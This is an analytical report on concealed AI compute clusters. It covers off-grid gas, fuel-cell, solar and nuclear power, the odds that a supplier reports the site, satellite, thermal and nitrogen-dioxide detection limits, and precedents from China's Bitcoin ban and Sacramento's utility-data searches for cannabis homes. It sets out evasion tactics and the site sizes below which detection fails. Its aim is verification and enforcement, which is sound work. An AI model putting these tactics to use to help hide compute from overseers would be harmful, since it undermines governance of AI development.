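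Replacing the pipeline company is difficult. In Texas, a developer can build its own connecting pipeline with approval from the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. Crusoe, a data center developer, applied to build one at Abilene. But someone still has to own the main pipeline it connects to and sell the gas. A private developer also can't force landowners to let the pipe cross their property, so each of them learns about the project, and one refusal can change the route. Projects that need federal approval take longer. A 13-mile line in Louisiana is scheduled to take 19 months from application to first gas.

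Delivering fuel by truck avoids the need for a pipeline, but the traffic attracts attention. A 150 MW plant running on diesel would need a tanker every 50 minutes, day and night. The cheat could divide the work among several hauliers so that no firm saw the total, but their drivers would meet at the same gate. Some leasing companies bring compressed natural gas by road while they wait for a pipeline. If each trailer held 400,000 cubic feet, the plant would need almost 90 a day.

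Cost would not rule out diesel for a single training run. Diesel would cost about $1 million a day at an assumed $4 a gallon, compared with about $144,000 for gas at $4 per million Btu. Over 100 days the difference is about $90 million, which is small next to the cost of the servers. A 10 MW cluster would need only two tanker loads a day, which many ordinary industrial sites receive.

### Fuel cells, solar panels and reactors

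Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit much less nitrogen oxide, so they often qualify for simpler air permits. But the operator still needs a gas supplier, and Bloom Energy has almost the whole fuel cell market, with 3.8 GW of the behind-the-meter AI orders that Holbrook and colleagues track, compared with 0.03 GW for FuelCell Energy. Bloom also does most of the installation and maintenance itself. A cheat who chose fuel cells would deal with fewer organisations, but Bloom would know a great deal and would be very hard to replace.

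Solar panels with batteries need no fuel supplier and no air permit for combustion, but they do need land. In a sunny place where panels produce on average a quarter of their maximum, supplying a constant 150 MW requires at least 600 MW of panels. At about seven acres per megawatt, they would cover 4,200 acres, or 6.5 square miles. Supplying the cluster through 16 hours without useful sunlight would take 2,400 megawatt-hours of storage, before any allowance for cloudy days.

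The nearest working example is far smaller. Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run a data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. It was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, but it has the grid as backup. A fully off-grid site would also need special equipment to keep its voltage steady and shut off short circuits safely. Many companies sell panels and batteries to all kinds of customers, so most of these suppliers could not tell an AI site from an ordinary solar farm, though the installers and the engineers who set up the controls could. Once running, the site would need very few outsiders.

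A nuclear reactor would involve the most outsiders. In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which examines the owner, the site and the design. The operator also needs licensed staff and enriched uranium, which few companies can supply. In many countries, international inspectors also track the nuclear material. Once fuelled, a conventional reactor can run for 18 months or more before refuelling. Using a reactor is close to hopeless for a company hiding a cluster from its own government, but a government that already operates reactors could divert some of their output without involving anyone new.

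### Do more suppliers make a leak more likely?

Each additional outsider who could report a hidden cluster lowers the chance that it stays secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a cluster on the grid depends on eight organisations: the utility, the grid operator, a chip seller, a builder, a landlord, an internet provider, a cooling company and a security firm. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting the cluster in any year, the chance that nobody reports it for a year is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent.

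Going off-grid removes the utility and the grid operator, but if the developer then needs a lessor, a gas supplier, an installer and a maintenance company, the total number of outside parties rises to ten.

| Case | Outside organisations | Secret lasts one year | Secret lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the grid | 8 | 66% | 13% |
| Without the utility and grid operator | 6 | 74% | 21% |
| The same, with four new suppliers | 10 | 60% | 8% |

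On these assumptions, self-generation makes exposure slightly more likely. That result could easily change, because organisations are neither independent nor equally likely to report. If one company leases, installs and maintains the generators, the four new suppliers become two, and the one-year figure returns to 66 percent. But that company might be more likely to leak than a single specialist, since more of its employees would know about the site.

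Outside events can affect every supplier at once. A new reward for informants might lead several of them to report in the same month, while a government secrecy order might keep them all from reporting. In the extreme case where either all of them report or none does, the cluster has a 95 percent chance of staying secret for the year, however many suppliers there are.

The answer can reverse if some parties are more likely to report than others. The utility and grid operator might each have a 10 percent chance of reporting, perhaps because they are used to dealing with regulators, while the four new suppliers might each have only a 1 percent chance because they depend on the customer. The secret would then have a 60 percent chance of lasting a year on the grid and a 71 percent chance off it. If instead the utility and grid operator each have a 1 percent chance of reporting because they cannot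 tell what the computers do, and a maintenance company that sees the power swings has a 10 percent chance, the secret has a 72 percent chance of lasting a year on the grid and a 57 percent chance off it.

Nobody has measured these odds. A leasing company is more likely than a utility to know that its customer runs AI, but it also has more to lose by reporting that customer. The number of suppliers matters less than whether at least one recognises the breach and has a reason to report it.

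### What changes when self-generation is ordinary?

When xAI brought in its first turbines in 2024, a data center with its own power station was unusual. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues were tracking 75 GW of firm equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. Much less is running so far, and Holbrook and colleagues expect such plants to power about 3 GW of computing in the United States by the end of the year.

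Most of the largest AI companies now have projects of this kind:

- Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW in 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron.
- Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas, and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming, where it will also have more than 1 GW of Mitsubishi turbines.
- OpenAI is about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 gas engines and 1.4 GW of computing.
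- Anthropic's main Texas campus will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation.

Smaller projects are also common. In December 2026, ERock, a maker of gas generators, announced an agreement to help deliver and install its machines at a 486 MW data center campus in Texas (Proctor 2026, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*).

This growth could help an enforcer, because more companies now understand what an AI power plant looks like and more people could recognise a hidden one. It could also make enforcement harder, because an order for 150 MW is only 0.2 percent of the 75 GW total and a supplier has little reason to wonder about it. A front company would not stand out either, as the Hatchbo contract shows.

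The loss of suspicion is probably the stronger effect. A larger industry mainly gives the cheat more suppliers to choose from, without requiring a hidden site to use more of them. In the invented example, going off-grid raised the number of outsiders from eight to ten. If each outsider's chance of reporting also fell from 5 percent to below about 4 percent because such sites had become routine, the secret would be safer than on the grid. At 2.5 percent, it would have a 78 percent chance of lasting a year.

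A developer hiding a cluster takes some risk by shopping around. If it asks five leasing companies for a price, it has to give all five some idea of the load and the location. The four that lose the contract know less than the winner, but they have no revenue to protect by staying quiet.

A hidden site among hundreds of lawful ones can avoid a supplier's suspicion, but a comparison of records could expose it. If leasing companies and engine makers had to give an enforcer their customers' addresses, the enforcer could see that the site was missing from the list of declared clusters. An effective cap on AI would also leave fewer lawful sites to hide among, because developers would cancel projects, and a new order for a plant built to handle AI loads would look odd. But the same cancellations would leave unused turbines and engines for sale, and a cheat could buy those without placing a new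 order.

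## Can self-built generation be detected without an informant?

A gas plant of several hundred megawatts is hard to hide from satellites and aircraft, even if none of its suppliers reports it. Cameras can pick out the generators, thermal sensors can show which ones are running, and instruments in orbit can detect the exhaust if it is dirty enough. These methods work much less well on a 10 MW plant. An image of a plant of any size doesn't establish what its electricity is used for.

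Satellites are especially useful when the government itself is cheating, because it can silence its suppliers but can't stop other countries' satellites from passing overhead.

### What a power plant gives off

A cluster powered by gas generators on site can give off about three times as much heat as the same cluster on the grid. Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so a 150 MW cluster on the grid gives off about 150 MW. Gas generators that are 34 percent efficient would burn about 440 MW of fuel to power it and release the other 290 MW as heat, mostly in their exhaust. The generators also emit nitrogen oxides, make noise and usually stand outdoors.

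The table compares ways to detect these signs. The figures for photographs come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and those for thermal satellites from Teague and colleagues.

| Method | Detail | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free satellite photographs | 10 m per pixel | Cleared land, new buildings | Too coarse for generators |
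| Commercial satellite photographs | 30 to 50 cm per pixel | Turbines, exhaust stacks, cooling fans | Cloud, and only the outside of buildings |
| Landsat 8 thermal images | 100 m per pixel | Heat from large areas | Too coarse for single buildings |
| HotSat-2 thermal images | 3.5 m per pixel | Which equipment is hot | Heat looks the same whatever the computers do |
| Thermal drones | Single turbines | Which turbines are running | Need access to the airspace |
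| Nitrogen dioxide satellites | Kilometres | Exhaust from large plants with poor controls | Miss well-controlled plants |
| Noise and vibration sensors | Must stand nearby | Running machinery, even underground | Can confirm a site but not search for one |

### Finding a site in photographs

A large pale roof in a satellite photograph could belong to a warehouse or a data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A site that makes its own power may not have a substation yet, but gas turbines are also recognisable. The Federation of American Scientists describes round exhaust stacks and square air filters, in neat rows that all face the same way.

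Epoch AI uses such features, along with permits and company statements, to map the world's AI data centers. In November 2025 its map covered about 15 percent of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten give the same share, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In late November the map had 96 sites, whose computing hardware Epoch AI estimated could draw 15.1 GW.

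The unmapped half is not evidence of secrecy, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 MW.

The map is also weaker evidence about secret sites than its size suggests, because the team first hears of most sites through a company announcement, a news report or a social-media post. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, for instance, the staff searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have occasionally found sites without such a tip. While studying a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they noticed others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, but they were already looking closely at a place full of data centers.

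Once the team has found a site, it can estimate the power from the cooling equipment. It counts the units, multiplies by the capacity of each, and divides by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gives 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

Estimates in other checks were less accurate, ranging from 77 to 118 percent of the comparison figure. Confusing two types of cooling unit once produced an estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

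### Checking what a company says

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite photographs with public statements about two sites. The first was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a free image from the previous day confirmed it. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the new date covered only a first phase.

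A photograph from May 2024, five months before the first announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Nobody could have told from it that a data center was coming.

An October 2025 image of the second site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, showed a third substation about as large as one that the utility, MLGW, had said would deliver 150 MW. The analyst inferred that the third would also deliver about 150 MW, which matched MLGW's published plan. Power estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW.

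Both sites were publicly known, so the comparison tests whether photographs can check a developer's claims, not whether they can reveal a hidden site. The Federation of American Scientists considers photographs poorly suited to finding unknown data centers because the buildings may look too generic.

### Using heat to see what is running

A thermal image can show whether a turbine seen in a photograph is running. In January 2026, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 metres per pixel. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* that heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the campus were active. SatVu said that a future group of satellites could take up to 20 images of a place each day.

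That resolution is a large improvement on Landsat 8, where one thermal pixel covers 10,000 square metres, five times the area of the building that Koopmanschap and Barten expect for a 10 MW cluster. At 3.5 metres, the same building would fill about 160 pixels. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes during the day, because the chips run and need cooling all the time. But a bitcoin mine, like the one in the Rockdale image, is just as steady and just as hot, so this method could mistake it for an AI cluster.

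Drones and light aircraft can get closer. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines at Colossus 1 were in use. Environmental groups' thermal images showed heat coming from 33, according to TIME's *‘We Are the Last of the Forgotten’*. At Southaven, where fences hide much of the plant from the road, a reporter's drone recorded 15 of the 27 turbines running in late January 2026, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. These results are among the clearest from any method, but they depended on a public site and open airspace, and a government hiding a cluster would refuse permission to fly.

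### Detecting exhaust from orbit

Burning gas in a turbine produces nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure by the sunlight it absorbs. NASA's TEMPO instrument scans North America every hour in daylight. TROPOMI, a European instrument, covers nearly the whole world about once a day. Their pixels are kilometres across, so each one measures the air over a neighbourhood rather than the exhaust from a single stack.

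*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) used both instruments to study the Southaven turbines. The researchers subtracted the amount of nitrogen dioxide over similar land 10 to 20 km away from the amount within 5 km of the plant. In the TROPOMI data, the difference was small every year from 2019 to 2025, then rose in 2026 by nearly four times the highest value in those seven years. The median change at 655 other locations was close to zero, so neither nationwide weather nor a revision of the satellite data can explain the rise.

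An enforcer could also use this comparison to search without a tip, by calculating the same change for every part of a country and investigating the places where the change was unusually large.

However, this would work only for very dirty plants. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) estimated the turbines' emissions from a year of TEMPO scans, after allowing for the wind. They averaged roughly 900 kg an hour, about 19 times the 47 kg an hour in the permit for the 41 permanent turbines. The method would not detect the permanent plant, of about 1,200 MW, if it met its permit. A TVA gas plant nearby averaged only 21 kg an hour.

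TEMPO probably can't detect a 150 MW plant, even one without good emission controls. The NAACP's lawyers estimate that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 53 kg an hour for every 150 MW, which is barely above the rate that the TEMPO study calls undetectable.

Other sources of pollution can also make the result hard to interpret. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024, around the time xAI's turbines arrived at Colossus 1. Average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis rose by 3 percent. The highest hourly reading close to the site rose by 79 percent, but that peak reflects very few hours. The researchers could not separate the turbines' effect from that of a nearby power station, which was also running more.

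### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what size each method of finding a hidden cluster stops working. For satellites, that size depends mostly on cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small |
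| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building this small is unusual. A 1 MW cluster looks like any other business with a chiller, and a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They assume about 1 kW per chip, while Patel and Nishball assume 1.5 kW.

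Their threshold rests on one experiment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images as data centers or other buildings. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites Clymer tested, and the number affects how much a perfect score means. If there were 30, a program that normally misses one site in ten would have about a 4 percent chance of finding them all. If there were ten, the chance would be 35 percent.

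They also do not report how often the program mistook another building for a data center. In a search of a whole country, that error could matter more than the misses. If the country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to check 1,000 buildings that were not data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

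Satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computing, so this threshold also becomes less useful as chips improve. If computing per watt grows 40 percent a year, a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 54,000 in five years.

### When the owner is hiding the site

Those results also assume that nobody is trying to avoid detection. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They do not expect electricity records to remove this uncertainty, because power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation and cannot detect off-grid supply.

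Koopmanschap and Barten instead use chip counts to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, the most a hidden cluster could contain. This limit is very loose, because Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the site with the most computing power on its map, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

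Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would need 75 to 100 sealed steel pods and a power cable from the shore. They think satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 km of the cluster, often inside the country's own territorial waters. Even then, the transformers' hum would resemble the sound of wind farms, ships and other electrical equipment.

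Building the cluster would be much easier to detect than running it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay a power cable of this size. Observers can follow these ships using satellites and ship-tracking signals. The few shipyards that can build the pods are large enough to watch from orbit.

The repairs would also attract attention. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. To fix some of those faults, a person has to replug or clean a part, which is very hard under water. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a much less likely hiding place than an ordinary industrial building, though the building might be easier to detect once it was running.

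On land, too, photographs show construction better than operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Turbines on trailers, like xAI's, require little construction that photographs could show. Archived images help, because an analyst who starts to suspect a building can look back at its construction. Images from before the roof went on may show how many rows of servers the builders planned for.

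### Does self-generation give a cluster away?

A power plant should make a cluster easier to find, because it adds heat, exhaust and large outdoor machines to a building that might otherwise pass for a warehouse. It also gives an enforcer a second clue that needs nobody's cooperation. Suppose that only 2 percent of the 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings have a sizeable power plant beside them. An enforcer looking for off-grid clusters could then cut the list to 20. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that combining clues narrows a search more when the clues are independent. These two are not fully independent, since a factory that needs heavy cooling is also more likely than most buildings to have its own generators.

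The generators may also be away from the data center, as they are at Colossus 2. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that a power plant or substation next to a data center may be unrelated to it.

Permits can reveal self-built generation, but not reliably. Epoch AI finds air permits among its most useful documents because they can give the address, the owner and the number of generators. However, Simon (2026) reports in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* that Texas regulators let AI data centers start up thousands of new pollution sources without public notice. A developer that breaks the rules may have no permit.

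Even when a plant is in plain view, officials may be slow to act. DataOne, an AI data center in Vineland, New Jersey, ran on more than 60 generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer, without permits. A thermal drone found dozens of them operating, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*. Using public records, Simon (2026) reports in *REVEALED* that the site polluted the air for nearly a year before state regulators stepped in. The state has since fined DataOne $1 million. Nobody had to search for this site, so the delay is little evidence of what satellites can find, but it suggests that an image is of little use unless someone is responsible for following it up.

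A more basic objection is that seeing a power plant does not show what it powers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can be used to tell AI data centers from other data centers, and say it may be hard to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI often cannot identify a site's user even after estimating its power and number of chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha campus, which has an estimated 237 MW of computing hardware, but marks the identification as speculative.

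The objection matters less under a ban on all undeclared clusters, because the enforcer needs only enough evidence to justify a visit, such as a power plant and large chillers at an address not on the list of declared sites. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. To inspect a site in another country, the enforcer needs a right to do so under the treaty. Without that right, the host government can say the building is a bitcoin mine, and satellite images are unlikely to prove otherwise.

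## What did earlier searches for hidden electricity users find?

Power records have helped find hidden electricity users before, but mainly when investigators already knew roughly where to look or what pattern to look for. Three searches are well documented: China's campaign against Bitcoin mines after it banned them in 2021, a California utility's search for homes used to grow cannabis, and the CIA's study of the power supply to Soviet nuclear plants. None closely matches the search for a hidden AI cluster. Bitcoin miners can spread their machines over thousands of small sites, a cannabis house uses about as much power as three to seven AI chips, and the Soviet plants belonged to the government that ran the grid.

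| Search | Load at one site | Main clue | Who held the power records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mines in China, from 2021 | Anything from one machine to many megawatts | Internet addresses seen by mining pools | Power companies and power stations |
| Cannabis homes in Sacramento, 2014–2024 | About 4 to 10 kilowatts | Monthly use and lighting cycles | A utility that was willing to search |
| Soviet nuclear plants, 1958–1959 | Up to about 1,000 MW | Power lines and generators | The Soviet state, which kept them secret |

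### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised computers day and night to solve puzzles that secure the currency. In May 2021 a Chinese vice-premier announced a national crackdown on mining. Dialogue Earth's *'Great mining migration'* reports that regional governments revoked mining companies' licences, cut off power to their sites and gave some firms seven days to close. One industry expert estimated that 90 percent of the country's mining centres had shut down by the end of June.

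Much of that shutdown was real. Researchers can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from how quickly it solves its puzzles, wherever the machines are. On 27 June it fell to 57.47 exahashes per second (EH/s), according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). An exahash is a billion billion attempts at a puzzle. By December the network was back up to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, so it had lost more than two-thirds of its computing power at the low point. Local officials could act this quickly because the companies had licences and supply contracts, and were not yet trying to hide.

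China's measured share of world mining fell to about zero in July and August. In September it was 22.29 percent, second only to the United States, although mining was illegal in China. Dialogue Earth puts the network's electricity use at around 120 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 13,700 MW. On that basis, China's share in September was roughly 3,000 MW, or 20 times the computing load of the 100,000-chip cluster.

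### Why the zero was probably not real

The Cambridge researchers use data from mining pools as a sample of the whole network, because they cannot see the mines directly. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' work and shares out the coins they earn. Members' machines connect to the pool over the internet, and their internet address normally shows which country they are in. Four pools gave the researchers totals for each location. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, put those pools at about 37 percent of the network's computing power.

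A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays the connection through a computer elsewhere, so the pool records the relay's location instead of the miner's. Germany appeared to have 3.06 percent of world mining and Ireland 1.97 percent, although the Cambridge researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

A distant relay slows the connection and can reduce a miner's income, so miners have a reason to choose one nearby. The researchers therefore think the error is usually moderate. But they suspect that many Chinese miners kept working after the ban, using foreign relays until they felt safe enough to return to relays inside China. They think nobody could have found or built untraceable sites for so many machines within a month.

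Their own figures support this. Dividing a country's computing power by its share of the network gives the network's total, so the totals for August and September can be compared. The American figure for September uses the 27.7 percent share reported in the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*.

| | August 2021 | September 2021 |
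|---|---|---|
| China | About 0 EH/s | 30 EH/s |
| United States | 43 EH/s | 38 EH/s |
| All countries except China | 121 EH/s | 106 EH/s |
| Whole network | 121 EH/s | 137 EH/s |

It is much more likely that the pools had been recording Chinese machines as foreign than that every Chinese mine was really off in August. If every mine had been off, miners elsewhere must have switched off a net 14 or 15 EH/s in September, while the network as a whole was growing quickly. If the pools had mislabeled the machines, nearly half of the mining that "returned" to China in September had already been running there in August, and the proportion would be higher if mining in other countries grew.

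Chinese miners may also have moved to a pool outside the sample, in which case they would have vanished from the data and reappeared if they came back. Under either explanation, the zero is poor evidence that the ban had closed every mine.

### How the miners stayed hidden

The Cambridge researchers list off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways that miners avoided the authorities. Their source was a news report, because data from mining pools cannot show where a mine gets its power. An industry insider identified only as Bob gave the South China Morning Post a similar account, saying that miners try not to use too much energy in one place "so the electrical company cannot detect any strange energy consumption".

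Both methods were easy for Chinese miners to adopt. Many mines in Sichuan were already connected directly to hydropower stations, which had more electricity than they could sell in the rainy season. Miners also moved much of their equipment across the country every year, so they could move it to avoid inspectors too. According to Rauchs, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1 percent at its peak, while the share of Xinjiang, in the north-west, fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent.

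Bitcoin mining has continued in China. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that in late 2025 one data firm put the country's share at 14 percent and another at 15 to 20 percent. The 14 percent figure comes from a different source than the 21.11 percent Cambridge measured in January 2022, so the difference does not show that mining declined. Much of the mining had probably never stopped, though Blockhead describes it as a comeback from zero.

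Sales of mining machines provide evidence that a VPN cannot distort. Canaan, a manufacturer, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. Some buyers may have sent their machines abroad, but a rise this large is hard to explain without new mines in China. This example also supports tracking AI chips from the factory, because growth that the mining ban was supposed to prevent could be seen in a manufacturer's accounts.

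However, some of the 14 percent may be mining that officials know about and tolerate, so the survival of these mines does not prove that nobody could find them. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that new projects were being built there to use surplus energy that the region could not send elsewhere. Miners who expected the police to intervene would be less likely to talk about such projects. Patrick Gruhn, the head of a financial technology company, told Reuters that the revival suggested local economic interests were making policy more flexible.

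### Can AI training be scattered in the same way?

A mining machine of that period drew about 3 kilowatts, so 3,000 MW would have run about a million of them. Split into groups of 100, they would have filled 10,000 sites drawing 0.3 MW each, too little for a power company to notice among workshops and farms. Miners can spread their machines out this way because each machine works on its own and needs only a modest internet connection.

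Training is much harder to split among small sites because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Even the divided clusters that Scher and Thiergart warn about would draw about 7.5 MW at each site, 25 times as much as one of those small mines. Serving users is easier to split, since separate groups of chips can answer different requests. The Chinese experience is therefore a better guide to how a banned AI service might survive than to how someone might train a new model.

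An AI enforcer would also have less information than the Cambridge researchers had. Anyone can see the Bitcoin network's total computing power, and miners have to contact a pool to get a share of its income. A hidden AI cluster adds to no public total and doesn't have to connect to anything outside.

### Cannabis growers in Sacramento

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) is a publicly owned utility that supplies California's capital and the surrounding area. In about 2014, it began helping police look for homes where people illegally grew cannabis under powerful lamps. City of Sacramento (2025) set out the procedure in a court filing:

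1. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD for the customers in certain zip codes who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in the previous month.
2. The employee removed addresses outside the city and returned the list.
3. SMUD checked the remaining homes for electricity use that stayed high for 12 or 18 hours a day. Growers typically give young plants 18 hours of light and mature plants 12.
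4. Officers received only the homes that passed both tests. They usually sent a warning letter to those using less than 8,000 kilowatt-hours and investigated the rest.

In October 2023, SMUD checked a list of 4,800 customers for the lighting cycle and found four that fitted. Its next three searches found nine, six and nine. The City's expert calculated that nearly 97 percent of the City's investigations into illegal growing had started with SMUD's data. The police therefore relied heavily on the utility, but this figure doesn't measure how often the utility was right.

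Earlier searches were much less selective. The *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), contains a log of requests and replies that the City accepted as accurate. EFF is a digital-rights group whose lawyers sued SMUD and the City. In May 2016, an officer asked SMUD's analyst for homes using more than 5,000 kilowatt-hours a month, but invited the analyst to go lower if the results would still "almost guarantee a grow". The analyst sent 222 addresses, all labelled as "growing".

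The number of homes listed also varied more than cannabis growing probably did. In one zip code, SMUD listed 72 homes in February 2018 and 148 in April. It seems more likely that the analyst's criteria changed than that illegal growing doubled in that time.

SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips, according to a count EFF published after the ruling. Some homes may be counted several times, since SMUD searched the same zip codes repeatedly.

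### False alarms and a falling threshold

Alfonso Nguyen, one of the people who sued, had never grown cannabis. A spinal injury prevents his body from regulating its temperature, so he heats or cools his home almost constantly. He also charges an electric wheelchair. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*, Nguyen (2025) describes a visit from two sheriff's deputies in May 2020. One accused him of growing marijuana, saying that SMUD had reported his high electricity use. When Nguyen refused to let them search without a warrant, that deputy called him a liar and at one point put a hand over a holstered gun. A few years earlier, another deputy had pushed past him and searched the house but found nothing.

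Other innocent explanations for high use include a large house, a heated swimming pool, Christmas lights and cryptocurrency mining. According to EFF, one SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kilowatt-hours at home in a month. That is above the limit that police later used.

SMUD's lawyers wrote in *Sacramento Municipal Utility District and Paul Lau's Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ* (2025) that a meter cannot identify the devices behind it, and that any explanation of a pattern is a "deductive guess" unless somebody sees the equipment. But analysts sometimes used irrelevant clues to explain what they saw. One told police that "multiple Asians" had reported living at a suspected address. SMUD's lawyers replied that the message was part of an exchange about a tip that had already described the suspects as Asian.

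The police also had to keep lowering their threshold, which EFF says fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. According to the City, growers had bought more efficient equipment to avoid detection. Each reduction brought more ordinary homes into the search, and the 2023 threshold was only about three times the use of an average American household.

An AI agreement would face the same problem sooner. The cannabis threshold fell by about 10 percent a year, while a threshold for AI clusters would have to fall by about 29 percent a year at the current rate of improvement in AI chips.

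In most other respects, finding an AI cluster through a utility should be easier. A 10 MW cluster uses about 7.2 million kilowatt-hours a month, about 2,600 times the lower cannabis threshold. SMUD had to sort through about 650,000 customers, but few utilities have more than a handful of customers as large as a 10 MW cluster, so somebody could visit them all. Investigating a warehouse by mistake would also do less harm than sending armed deputies to a disabled man's gate.

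However, the utility would lack a clue as good as the lighting cycle. SMUD's hourly readings could show lamps that stayed on for half a day, but the method Kimpson and colleagues tested for detecting AI training needs at least 7,200 readings an hour.

### What the courts allowed

On 20 November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that SMUD had broken a California law that requires publicly owned utilities to keep customers' data confidential. The law lets police obtain data for an "ongoing investigation", but Chang decided that routine requests for entire zip codes, without evidence of a particular crime, did not qualify. The final order, Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), came in January and forbids SMUD to hand over data on entire zip codes unless there is an ongoing investigation.

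The ruling still lets SMUD answer requests about individual suspects. Chang rejected the claim that the searches violated California's constitution, along with all the claims against the City. The case concerned homes, where electricity use can reveal when people sleep or go away, and a company has a weaker claim to that kind of privacy in its data center. A legislature that wanted utilities to report large AI sites could permit that in the statute.

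An informal arrangement like Sacramento's can also be hard for outsiders to check. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), SMUD had kept few of its communications with police, so the lawyers had to reconstruct the program from nearly 100,000 pages, some of them subpoenaed from other local governments. Treaty partners might have the same difficulty finding out whether a utility had reported a suspicious customer.

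### Power records and a thermal camera

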